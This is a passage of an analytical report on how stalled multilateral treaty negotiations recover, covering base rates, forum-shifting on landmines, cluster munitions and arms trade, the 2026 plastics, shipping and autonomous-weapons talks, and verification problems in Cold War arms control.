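| Nearly complete draft | 7 of 11 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 11 | 1 of 14 |
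| Few blocking states | 9 of 12 | 6 of 13 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 13 |
| Majority able to outvote objectors | 4 of 4 | 11 of 21 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 21 |
| Verification needed between rivals | 3 of 5 | 12 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 20 |

Having a nearly complete draft was associated with faster recovery but made little difference to whether stalled talks recovered at all. Some talks with such a draft finished it within a year, but most were stuck for a long time. The last unresolved point may be the one on which nobody can give way. In 2000, delegates negotiating performers' rights had agreed on 19 of 20 articles, but they needed more than 11 years to agree on the last one. The draft convention on terrorism has been largely ready for two decades, but governments cannot agree on whom it should cover.

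A draft can also lose its value. Most governments had approved a draft agreement on shipping, but 20 months later negotiators are starting on another.

Talks with few blocking states later reached agreement in 75 percent of cases (9 of 12), compared with 46 percent (6 of 13) for the other talks. This difference could easily be due to chance. If the 15 agreements were assigned at random among the 25 cases, the group with few blocking states would receive nine or more about 14 percent of the time. Counting the members of the European Community separately would move the ozone talks and the Uruguay Round into the other group and cut the gap from 29 percentage points to 17. Reliably detecting a 29-point difference would require about 80 cases.

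The most striking result is that all four negotiations in which supporters could outvote objectors reached agreement within a year. If outcomes were assigned to the negotiations at random, this would happen only about once in 840 tries. The result still calls for caution because all four cases are recent and three also had a nearly complete draft. It is also much easier to judge that supporters had the votes after a text has passed. Only the arms trade treaty passed with governments voting against it. In the other three, the possibility of a vote may have encouraged compromise or made no difference.

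Negotiators also cannot always use a majority that they have in principle. When the shipping talks failed again in December 2026, the head of the International Maritime Organization said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to put into practice, Gao reports.

In five of the negotiations, an agreement needed verification between rivals. Three of the five led to some agreement, the same share (60 percent) as among the other 20, but only one led to a full agreement, compared with 9 of the other 20. The two partial agreements avoided much of the verification problem. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require inspections of the nuclear powers' weapons.

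For this group, the corrected base rate is 57 percent for any agreement (interval 22 to 88 percent) and 29 percent for a full agreement (interval 4 to 64 percent). These intervals are so wide that the history of each of the five cases is more useful than the rates.

The whole comparison has the same problem, though less severely. It involves eight tests on 25 cases. Even if none of the features mattered, eight independent tests would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one result that passed the usual 5 percent threshold. The four features also overlap, and there are too few cases to separate their effects. A forecaster could reasonably use them to adjust the base rate by about ten percentage points, but not by forty.

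### Alliance talks before 1945

Two larger collections of negotiations provide a check, although neither measures quite the same thing. The political scientist Paul Poast searched published diplomatic histories for attempts to form military alliances. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast 2013) lists 308 such negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European state. Of these, 181 ended in agreement and 127, or 41 percent, did not.

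Failed negotiations make up about half the sample in Poast's later book, *Arguing About Alliances*, according to *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021). The difference is probably due to the book's narrower sample, which includes only pacts with a promise to attack or defend, negotiated by no more than five states.

These figures show how often talks fail, but not how often failed talks later succeed, because a group of states that failed once and succeeded later would appear as two negotiations. The figures also show how much a list of treaties can leave out. Standard data on alliances contain only the successes, so a researcher who relied on them would miss the 41 percent of attempts that failed.

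The great powers also reached agreement less often than some smaller states. Russia, Germany, France, Austria and Britain succeeded in 41 to 54 percent of their alliance negotiations, while Serbia, Poland, Greece and Bulgaria did substantially better. Poast does not explore the reason in depth, but suggests that large countries had the resources and motivation to negotiate more often. If that led them to enter less promising talks, it would explain their lower success rate.

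Poast's critics raise two problems that also affect the 25 cases. Brett Ashley Leeds asks whether talks that aimed at a defence pact but ended with a promise to consult each other count as a failure or a success. A grade of "partial" records this problem without solving it. Tongfi Kim finds that Poast uses two definitions of an attractive outside option. In the statistics, it is enough for one participant to have another ally, while in the case studies every participant needs an alternative. The classification of the Anglo-German talks of 1901 depends on which definition is used. Since a careful scholar had this difficulty with a single feature, the letters in the table above may also be inconsistent.

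### Talks during wars

Eric Min's *Quantifying Two Centuries of War*, a chapter of the book *Words of War*, covers 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The warring sides held 189 periods of negotiation. Forty-nine of these, or 26 percent, ended the war, and after the other 140 the fighting continued. (The next chapter counts 52 successes and 137 failures, a discrepancy too small to matter here.)

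Most of the gap between the 26 percent and the 60 percent success rate for stalled multilateral talks arises because Min counts each period of talks separately. The truce talks in the Korean War broke off in August 1951 and again in October 1952, and succeeded in July 1953. Min counts these as two failures and a success. Under the rules used for the table above, they would be a single stalled negotiation that recovered. Since a war can end only once, the 49 successful periods ended 49 of the 92 wars, or 53 percent, and the 92 include wars in which the two sides never talked.

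This distinction matters for any forecast. The chance that the next session succeeds is much lower than the chance that some later session does.

Min also finds that talks the warring sides sought themselves ended the war 34 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for talks that outsiders pressed on them. According to Min's next chapter, *Fighting to Talk*, outside pressure led to 23 percent of negotiations in wars before 1945 and 67 percent afterwards. Min argues that such pressure makes it easier for governments to talk without intending to settle. Min also finds that many mediators step in early, before anyone can tell how hard a war will be to end. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the lower success rate, that mediators choose the hardest wars.

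Similarly, governments may accept a multilateral mandate to negotiate mainly to avoid looking obstructive. If so, more negotiations will begin and a smaller share will succeed. The success rate from a period when mandates were hard to obtain would then be too high an estimate for a period when they are easy to get.

### What the list probably gets wrong

The most obvious danger is that the sample omits failures that people have forgotten. The 28 candidates are negotiations that people still discuss, and a treaty gives people a reason to discuss the failures that came before it. Adding five failures would lower the base rate for any agreement from 59 to 50 percent, and adding 13 would lower it to 40 percent. The records of the UN's specialized agencies may well contain that many.

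But some recoveries must have been forgotten too. When delegates miss a deadline and finish the text six months later, few people outside the talks remember the delay. These mild stalls may be even easier to overlook than lasting failures, so it is hard to know which way the list is biased. It probably has too few of both and too many dramatic cases.

Secret talks are missing altogether. Min warns of a similar gap in the wartime data, which include no secret negotiations after 1965, presumably because later ones are still classified.

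Missing records can distort findings about causes as well as totals. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) found that offering trade concessions raised the chance of an alliance agreement by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945. But historians may have recorded fewer of the offers made in failed talks, and once Poast allowed for this, the largest possible effect was 23 points. The same problem could affect the features in the table above, since a nearly complete draft is more likely to be remembered if governments later adopted it.

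A second danger is counting a loosely related treaty as the eventual success of a stalled negotiation. The longer the wait, the more likely some later treaty is to cover a related subject. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep the weapons that the 1946 commission was supposed to eliminate, and the Law of the Sea Convention came from a much broader negotiation than the one that failed in 1960. Counting both of the earlier negotiations as failures would lower the base rate from 59 to 52 percent. The shares settled within two, five and ten years would stay the same, because both treaties took at least 20 years. The ten-year figure of 50 percent is therefore a more reliable starting point than the overall base rate.

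The matching can also be too strict. The table stops at the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, but the General Assembly adopted a comprehensive ban in 1996, more than 34 years after the first attempt at one stalled. Counting the later treaty, which has never entered into force, would raise the rate for full agreements from 41 to 44 percent.

Finally, many of the cases are related, so they carry less information than independent cases would. The fisheries talks grew out of the Doha mandate, so one decision in 2001 accounts for both a success and an open case. The talks on landmines and cluster munitions took place in the same forum under the same consensus rule. The United States and Saudi Arabia oppose the strongest proposals on both plastics and shipping, and a change in US policy could settle both. If the 25 cases carried only as much information as about 15 independent ones with the same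 share of successes, the interval around the 59 percent would widen to between 35 and 80 percent.

A subtler problem is that governments choose which negotiations to begin. In the discussion of Poast's book, Scott Wolford points out that states consider visible obstacles before they start negotiating, so the data leave out the hopeless cases. As a result, those obstacles will seem to matter less than they do. Verification is a likely example. Rivals that see no way to check each other's compliance may never agree on a mandate, so the five cases in the table are probably the more promising ones. The base rates apply to talks that had a mandate and then stalled, and are likely too high for subjects on which governments have not yet agreed to negotiate a treaty.

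## Getting round a blocking state by changing the forum or the voting rule

A stalled negotiation can end when the objectors change their minds, when the other governments weaken the text until the objectors accept it, or when the others go ahead without them. Most recoveries have involved some compromise, and 11 of the 15 later agreements in the list of 25 cases came from the forum that had stalled. But supporters have also got round objectors to adopt three weapons treaties since 1997, each time in less than two years.

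### The consensus rule and two ways round it

A consensus rule usually covers procedure as well as the final text, so a single government can hold up talks by objecting to the agenda or to who attends. Brazil (2025) complained that "procedural impasses" had prevented the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) from discussing substance. Changing a consensus rule normally requires consensus too.

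Major powers often join talks only if decisions are made by consensus. The United States set that condition in 2009 when it agreed to negotiate an arms trade treaty. Other governments accept the condition because they hope a major power will join a treaty it helped write, but the United States agreed to the biosafety protocol and then did not join it.

Supporters of a treaty who give up on consensus have two main options. They can set their own voting rule at a separate conference for governments that share their goal. Or they can take the text to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, as supporters of the comprehensive nuclear test ban did in 1996. A treaty made either way binds only the states that join it.

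| Treaty | Consensus talks fell short | Adopted | Vote | Main powers that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | May 1996 | Oslo, 18 September 1997 | None; 122 states signed that December | US, Russia, China, India |
| Cluster munitions | November 2006 | Dublin, 30 May 2008 | None; 107 states took part | US, Russia, China, India |
| Arms trade | July 2012 and March 2013 | UN General Assembly, 2 April 2013 | 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions | Russia, China and India abstained |

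### Landmines and cluster munitions

In May 1996 the members of the CCW tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the mines. That October Canada invited interested governments to a meeting in Ottawa. On the last day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking their governments to come back and sign a ban before the end of 1997. Austria drafted a treaty. Governments that wanted a full say in the final conference first had to endorse the goal of a ban. The conference could adopt the treaty by a two-thirds vote.

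When the United States joined the talks in Oslo, it asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and a nine-year delay before parts of the ban took effect. In Geneva it could have blocked the treaty until it got both. The Oslo rules did not allow that, and the other governments refused its requests, so the United States did not sign.

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. When the CCW declined to start negotiations on a ban in November 2006, Norway announced its own talks. At the first meeting, in February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments present committed to finishing a treaty by the end of 2008. The United States stayed away but still influenced the treaty, because its allies insisted on a clause that lets members fight alongside countries that still use the weapons.

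Leaving the CCW also made a later agreement within it harder to reach. In 2011 the United States and other military powers supported a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 governments, many of them members of the new treaty, opposed the protocol because they thought it would make newer cluster munitions look legitimate. The protocol failed, which left the powers outside the treaty with no new rules on cluster munitions.

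### The arms trade treaty

The arms trade talks began under a consensus rule, and the July 2012 conference ended when the United States, followed by Russia and others, asked for more time. The General Assembly called a second conference for March 2013, again under consensus. It also asked for a report on the outcome as soon as that conference ended, so supporters could go straight to the Assembly if the talks failed.

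On 28 March, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. Mexico suggested adopting it anyway, since nobody had defined consensus, but Russia objected. Five days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by a large majority, with only the three objectors to the text voting against it.

The vote bypassed three governments that sold few of the world's weapons. The United States voted in favour, partly because negotiators had already met some of its demands, such as lighter rules for ammunition. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for overriding a few isolated objectors at the end of a negotiation. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties are better precedents for cases where the objectors are the main military powers.

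### Whether states outside a treaty change their conduct

Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But countries that did not expect to need mines gave up the least by joining, so a harder test of the treaty is whether states outside it also changed their behaviour.

For about two decades some of them did. The United States has barely used antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and the legal trade in them has almost ended. Some of this restraint came before the treaty, as the United States suspended its mine exports in 1992. The stigma on cluster munitions probably had more effect. Textron, the last American company making them, stopped in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate.

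Much of the restraint disappeared when a major war began. Russia has mined large areas of Ukraine since 2022, and both sides have fired cluster munitions. The United States started sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved supplying antipersonnel mines in November 2024, even though Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Ukraine cannot legally withdraw from the landmine treaty while it is at war, so in July 2025 it announced it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

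The five countries that left all border Russia, which never joined, and they argued that they might need mines to stop an invasion. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed. About 160 countries remain members, though most face no comparable threat. The withdrawals suggest that when a main power stays outside a weapons treaty, its neighbours will remain in it only as long as they feel safe.

The effect of the arms trade treaty is harder to judge. China joined in 2020, seven years after abstaining, so adopting a treaty by vote need not keep a reluctant power out permanently. The United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. Britain and France, both members, kept selling weapons to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen.

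### Plastics: moving towards the objectors

The committee negotiating a plastics treaty has neither persuaded the objecting countries nor bypassed them. Its draft rules would allow a two-thirds vote when efforts to reach consensus fail. In 2023 several countries, many of them oil producers, objected to that rule, and after two days of argument the committee left the question open. Any attempt to vote would therefore start with a dispute over whether voting was allowed.

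The text has since moved towards the objectors, who oppose limits on plastic production. *Plastikabkommen* (Jendrischik, 2026) attributes the failures in Busan and Geneva largely to the dispute over these limits. Campaigners complained that the chair's new negotiating paper, issued in August 2026, weakened key measures (SEJ, *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'*, 2026). The chair's December revision would exclude hydrocarbons, the raw material of most plastic, from the treaty. Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch* condemns this change as giving up on reducing plastics. Heads of delegation will meet in January to prepare for the March session in Nairobi.

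Supporters of limits may also find it harder to put public pressure on the objectors. Eco-Business's *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry* reports that some supporters of a strong treaty feel excluded from the restarted talks.

The roughly 100 countries that want a treaty to cover plastic production could write their own. Its success would depend partly on whether they could restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave them a reason to join. Plastic is in so many products and packages that similar restrictions would be much harder to enforce. Without them, production could move to countries outside the treaty.

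### Shipping: when the objectors win the vote

In the shipping talks, supporters of the climate rules lost even though they didn't need consensus. The International Maritime Organization can adopt such rules with a two-thirds majority of the countries that belong to the relevant convention and vote. In April 2025, 63 governments voted to approve the draft and 16 voted against it.

Before the October meeting that was supposed to adopt the draft, the United States threatened the draft's supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning for a year, which needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49. A powerful government without a veto can still change how others vote, and it has to win over fewer of them if it only wants a delay.

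Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reported that the framework came out of a negotiating round in September 2026 largely intact despite American pressure. Three months later, governments reopened its main provisions. Carbon Brief describes the text approved in December as weaker than the measures they had agreed in 2025.

The organization did not put the original framework to a vote. Under the outline now being discussed, the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would begin their first compliance period in 2030. Gao reports that the main dispute is still over a compulsory price on emissions, and that the United States has proposed voluntary rewards instead. The organization's head, Arsenio Dominguez, blamed the difficulties on changes of government, new priorities and unexpected conflicts.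 That explanation is plausible, but the adjournment gave these problems another year to arise.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts began work in 2017 but failed to agree on a substantive report in 2021. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, attributes much of that failure to Russia, along with India and Cuba. The chair published the draft as a personal summary, which did not commit any state.

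In 2023 members gave the experts a new task, to agree by consensus on what an instrument might contain, "without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair developed a draft over the following sessions. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The first 42 included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* notes that Britain did not join them, although it prefers the CCW to other forums.

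The experts agreed on a set of elements in September 2026, after the United States and Russia had weakened them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed to turn the elements into a treaty. Under their plan, governments would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The proposal did not specify which weapons to ban or restrict.

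Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version, with 15 days of negotiation in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. On 29 October a committee of the General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Three countries had opposed a similar resolution in 2024, and the United States was not among them.

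### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument by the middle of the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

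The supporters then gave way step by step. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. A "protocol" became an instrument with some binding and some non-binding parts, which governments would presume to be a protocol, and later that presumption was dropped. Under the text at about two in the morning, experts would still "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

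Løvold opposes the outcome and works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reporting supports the main points. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes a softened agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Her praise is partly justified, because the experts previously had to write elements of an instrument and now have to write the instrument itself. But the new mandate still requires consensus and still does not say whether the instrument will be binding, so the objectors can raise all their objections again in 2028.

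### What Russia and the United States object to

The United States holds that international humanitarian law, which already governs how armies fight, also covers autonomous weapons. It would prefer guidelines to a new treaty, and Russia, India and Turkey support this, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The United States has also argued since 2018 that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. If that is right, a broad ban could prevent the use of weapons that do less harm than the alternatives.

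Russia likewise considers existing law sufficient. Løvold reports that the head of its delegation also said in Geneva that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a real constraint or a way to avoid arguing about the text.

Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law does not specify how much control a human must have over an attack. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). A treaty that banned only these weapons would still allow many of the weapons the United States says are more precise.

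Military interest probably matters as much as the legal argument. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules in Geneva. With so many military powers opposed, Russia's agreement to the word "negotiate" would not have been enough to produce a treaty.

### Whether supporters should leave the forum

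The CCW adopted its most recent protocol in 2003, and the new mandate gives every member a veto in 2028. Løvold concludes that governments that want rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Delay is also risky, because armies will find these weapons harder to give up once they depend on them. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed to fast-moving military technology.

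Enough countries seem to support binding rules to make a separate treaty possible. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 in favour, more than adopted the cluster munitions treaty. The 163 votes in the General Assembly are weaker evidence, because that resolution asked for talks within the CCW and did not specify a binding result. Some important supporters are also not fully committed to binding rules. In November France called for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

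States could also pursue a new protocol within the convention. Under Article 8, any member can propose one, and if a majority of members (at least 65) agrees, a conference open to all states must be held (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The 98 states that supported a binding instrument in November would be more than enough if most of them are members. However, Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so objectors could argue that they still have a veto.

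The best argument for staying in the CCW is that rules on autonomous weapons would achieve little without the countries that build them. The CCW has brought major military powers into an agreement before. In October 1995, at the same conference that ran out of time on landmines, members agreed to ban blinding laser weapons, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) cites this as proof that early action works, because the ban came before the weapons were in wide use. The timing may also explain why consensus was possible, since no major army had to give up a weapon it relied on. Autonomous weapons may already be past that stage, as activists say that drones able to strike without human control have been used in a few conflicts.

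Whether supporters should stay in the existing forum or leave depends on how likely a treaty that includes the United States and Russia is, and on how much a treaty without them is worth. If supporters value the fuller treaty at 100 and the smaller one at 30, and leaving ends any chance of the fuller one, then staying is better only if that chance is above 30 percent, ignoring any harm from delay. The decline of the landmine trade is a reason to value the smaller treaty at more than 30, while the war in Ukraine and the withdrawals are reasons to value it at less. Landmines may also be a poor guide to autonomous weapons, because they were a cheap, old weapon for which rich armies had substitutes, whereas autonomous weapons are becoming more useful every year.

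Leaving a forum may not end the chance of a wider treaty, since China eventually joined the arms trade treaty. A believable threat to leave could also make objectors more flexible, if they would rather help write the rules than see others write stricter ones. In Geneva the threat did not work. Belgium had warned in October that failure would seriously weaken confidence in the forum, and Stop Killer Robots had urged governments to reject any mandate for less than a protocol. But a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they were afraid of going home with nothing. Russia and the United States had little reason to concede to governments that were more worried than they were about the talks failing.

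## Arms control between rivals and the problem of verification

A limit on American and Soviet nuclear weapons needed both countries to agree, unlike the landmine ban, which other governments could adopt without the United States or Russia. No vote or change of forum could get around a refusal by either superpower. Five of the 25 stalled negotiations needed verification between rivals, and three of those five led to some agreement.

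### Why rivals find it hard to check on each other

A state that gives up a weapon wants to find out in time to respond if its rival is secretly building one. Inspectors who can go anywhere will usually detect this, but they will also learn where the rival's bases are and which are badly defended. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may be too dangerous for the other.

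Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as one of their examples. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him. American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that he was mainly protecting himself, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams.

Their model shows when a deal can survive. Suppose a state is tempted to build a banned weapon in secret. Let λ be the chance that it succeeds before its rival can respond, and τ the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The attempt costs k, and the weapon would be worth G. The two sides together save S by avoiding an arms race, and the rival can offer up to all of S as a reward for compliance. Leaving out discounting, the state can be held to the deal if

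(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If S = 20, G = 100, k = 2 and λ = 10 percent, the expected gain from cheating is 8 and the expected loss is 2 + 18τ, so the deal holds if the rival would detect at least a third of such attempts.

Inspections raise τ, but they also give the rival knowledge that it could use in a conflict. If that knowledge is worth X, the rival must get at least X from the deal, or it will do better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. That leaves at most S − X to reward the inspected state.

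| Chance of detecting an unfinished attempt | Most that the inspectors' knowledge can be worth |
|---|---|
| 33% | 0 |
| 60% | 7.5 |
| 100% | 12 |

If inspections detect 60 percent of attempts to cheat but also reveal secrets worth 10, the deal fails, even though both sides would prefer it to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can achieve little before its rival responds. Without that assumption, detection may not be enough to prevent cheating. If λ were 25 percent and the other figures stayed the same, the state would gain 23 by cheating and could lose at most 20, so even perfect detection would not deter it.

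Rivals can verify arms limits without inspections when each can observe the other's weapons from outside. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships, which took years to build in yards where spies could count them. The same powers never agreed to limit aircraft, because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track of what it was making. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had.

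### From the Baruch Plan to the non-proliferation treaty

The first talks on controlling nuclear weapons began when only the United States had them. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons, with safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". The American delegate Bernard Baruch quoted this mandate in the speech reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*.

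The American experts who prepared the plan, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not work. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Baruch, a financier, kept much of this but added punishments that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the plan would also have started with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its scientific progress and its uranium supplies. The Americans knew neither, and the plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal both first.

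The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on the bomb first and controls considered later. Neither side showed any willingness to compromise over the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that some American allies, including Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, also disliked American inflexibility. On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in November 1948 by 40 votes to 6, but this also had no effect.

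Better inspection terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for international inspection bodies in November 1946, but a scientific adviser had just warned that the Soviet position looked weak without such a proposal. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, although two science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, and Zaidi and Dafoe write that it surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

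The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear material. The five states that had already tested a weapon kept theirs, so the United States and the Soviet Union did not have to open their weapons sites to each other.

### Test bans

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in Geneva in 1958. Tests in the air were fairly easy to detect from abroad, but underground tests were harder because the instruments of the time could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. The Western powers wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet government called compulsory inspections espionage.

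By the early 1960s the two sides had agreed to some inspections in principle but were arguing about how many. According to an appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they got past this by leaving underground tests out of the 1963 treaty and banning only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty therefore didn't depend on solving the inspection problem, which remained unsolved.

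The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow the arms race, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for almost three more decades.

In 1996, governments adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. A worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, already planned by then, has since detected every test that North Korea has announced. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections once it is in force, but that requires ratification by all 44 listed states. Several have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Some senators doubted that anyone could detect very small explosions, while others worried that American weapons would become unreliable without tests, a problem that better detection would not solve.

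### Reykjavik and the INF treaty

The talks on medium-range missiles are the best-documented example of rivals changing their minds about inspections, though they are not among the 25 cases because they involved only two governments. The Soviet SS-20 could hit targets across Europe, and the American Pershing II could reach the Soviet Union within minutes. Both travelled on mobile launchers, which were hard to track by satellite.

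In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth technology. Some called the American demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether. Coe and Vaynman note in their appendix that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse. Such public offers are poor evidence of what a government would sign.

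Presidents Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986 and discussed getting rid of all their nuclear weapons. The summit failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine American research on missile defence to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Four months later Gorbachev agreed to negotiate a separate deal on medium-range missiles, and the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987.

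By then negotiators had found a safer way to inspect, using instruments that each measured one thing and revealed little else. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, and the first stages of the two missiles were identical. American engineers built an X-ray device for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another instrument, which told the two missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

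The Soviet leadership had also changed its view of the risk. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders outvoted him. Several of them had decided that the generals were protecting their own reputations more than the country's security.

This episode makes Coe and Vaynman's explanation harder to test. The Soviet divisions were in the same condition before and after the meeting, but how much the leaders minded others seeing it had changed. If the danger of inspection depends on who is judging it, a change in political relations can look like a change in the trade-off.

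### European troop cuts

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began talks on reducing their forces in central Europe in 1973. They never agreed on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had there, so they could not settle how many each side should withdraw. NATO's estimates were well above the figures the Warsaw Pact supplied. NATO wanted inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted for most of the talks.

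The talks closed without result in February 1989, and a new negotiation opened the next month. It covered a larger area, from the Atlantic to the Urals, but focused on tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons instead of soldiers, who are harder to count. It produced the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, with on-site inspections much like those for nuclear weapons, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes.

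The change of unit helped, but it cannot explain why the new talks succeeded in 21 months after nearly 16 years of failure. The Soviet Union was giving up the position that its secrecy had protected. Gorbachev had announced large one-sided troop cuts in December 1988, and the communist governments of eastern Europe fell during the talks.

### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining it. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The chair had produced a complete draft by 2001, but the United States rejected it that July and the talks collapsed.

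The American delegation said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. These reasons match both halves of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Secrecy had also been a concern in 1991, when the United States turned down stronger monitoring mainly to protect its own research on biological defence, according to a history of the Soviet programme that Coe and Vaynman cite.

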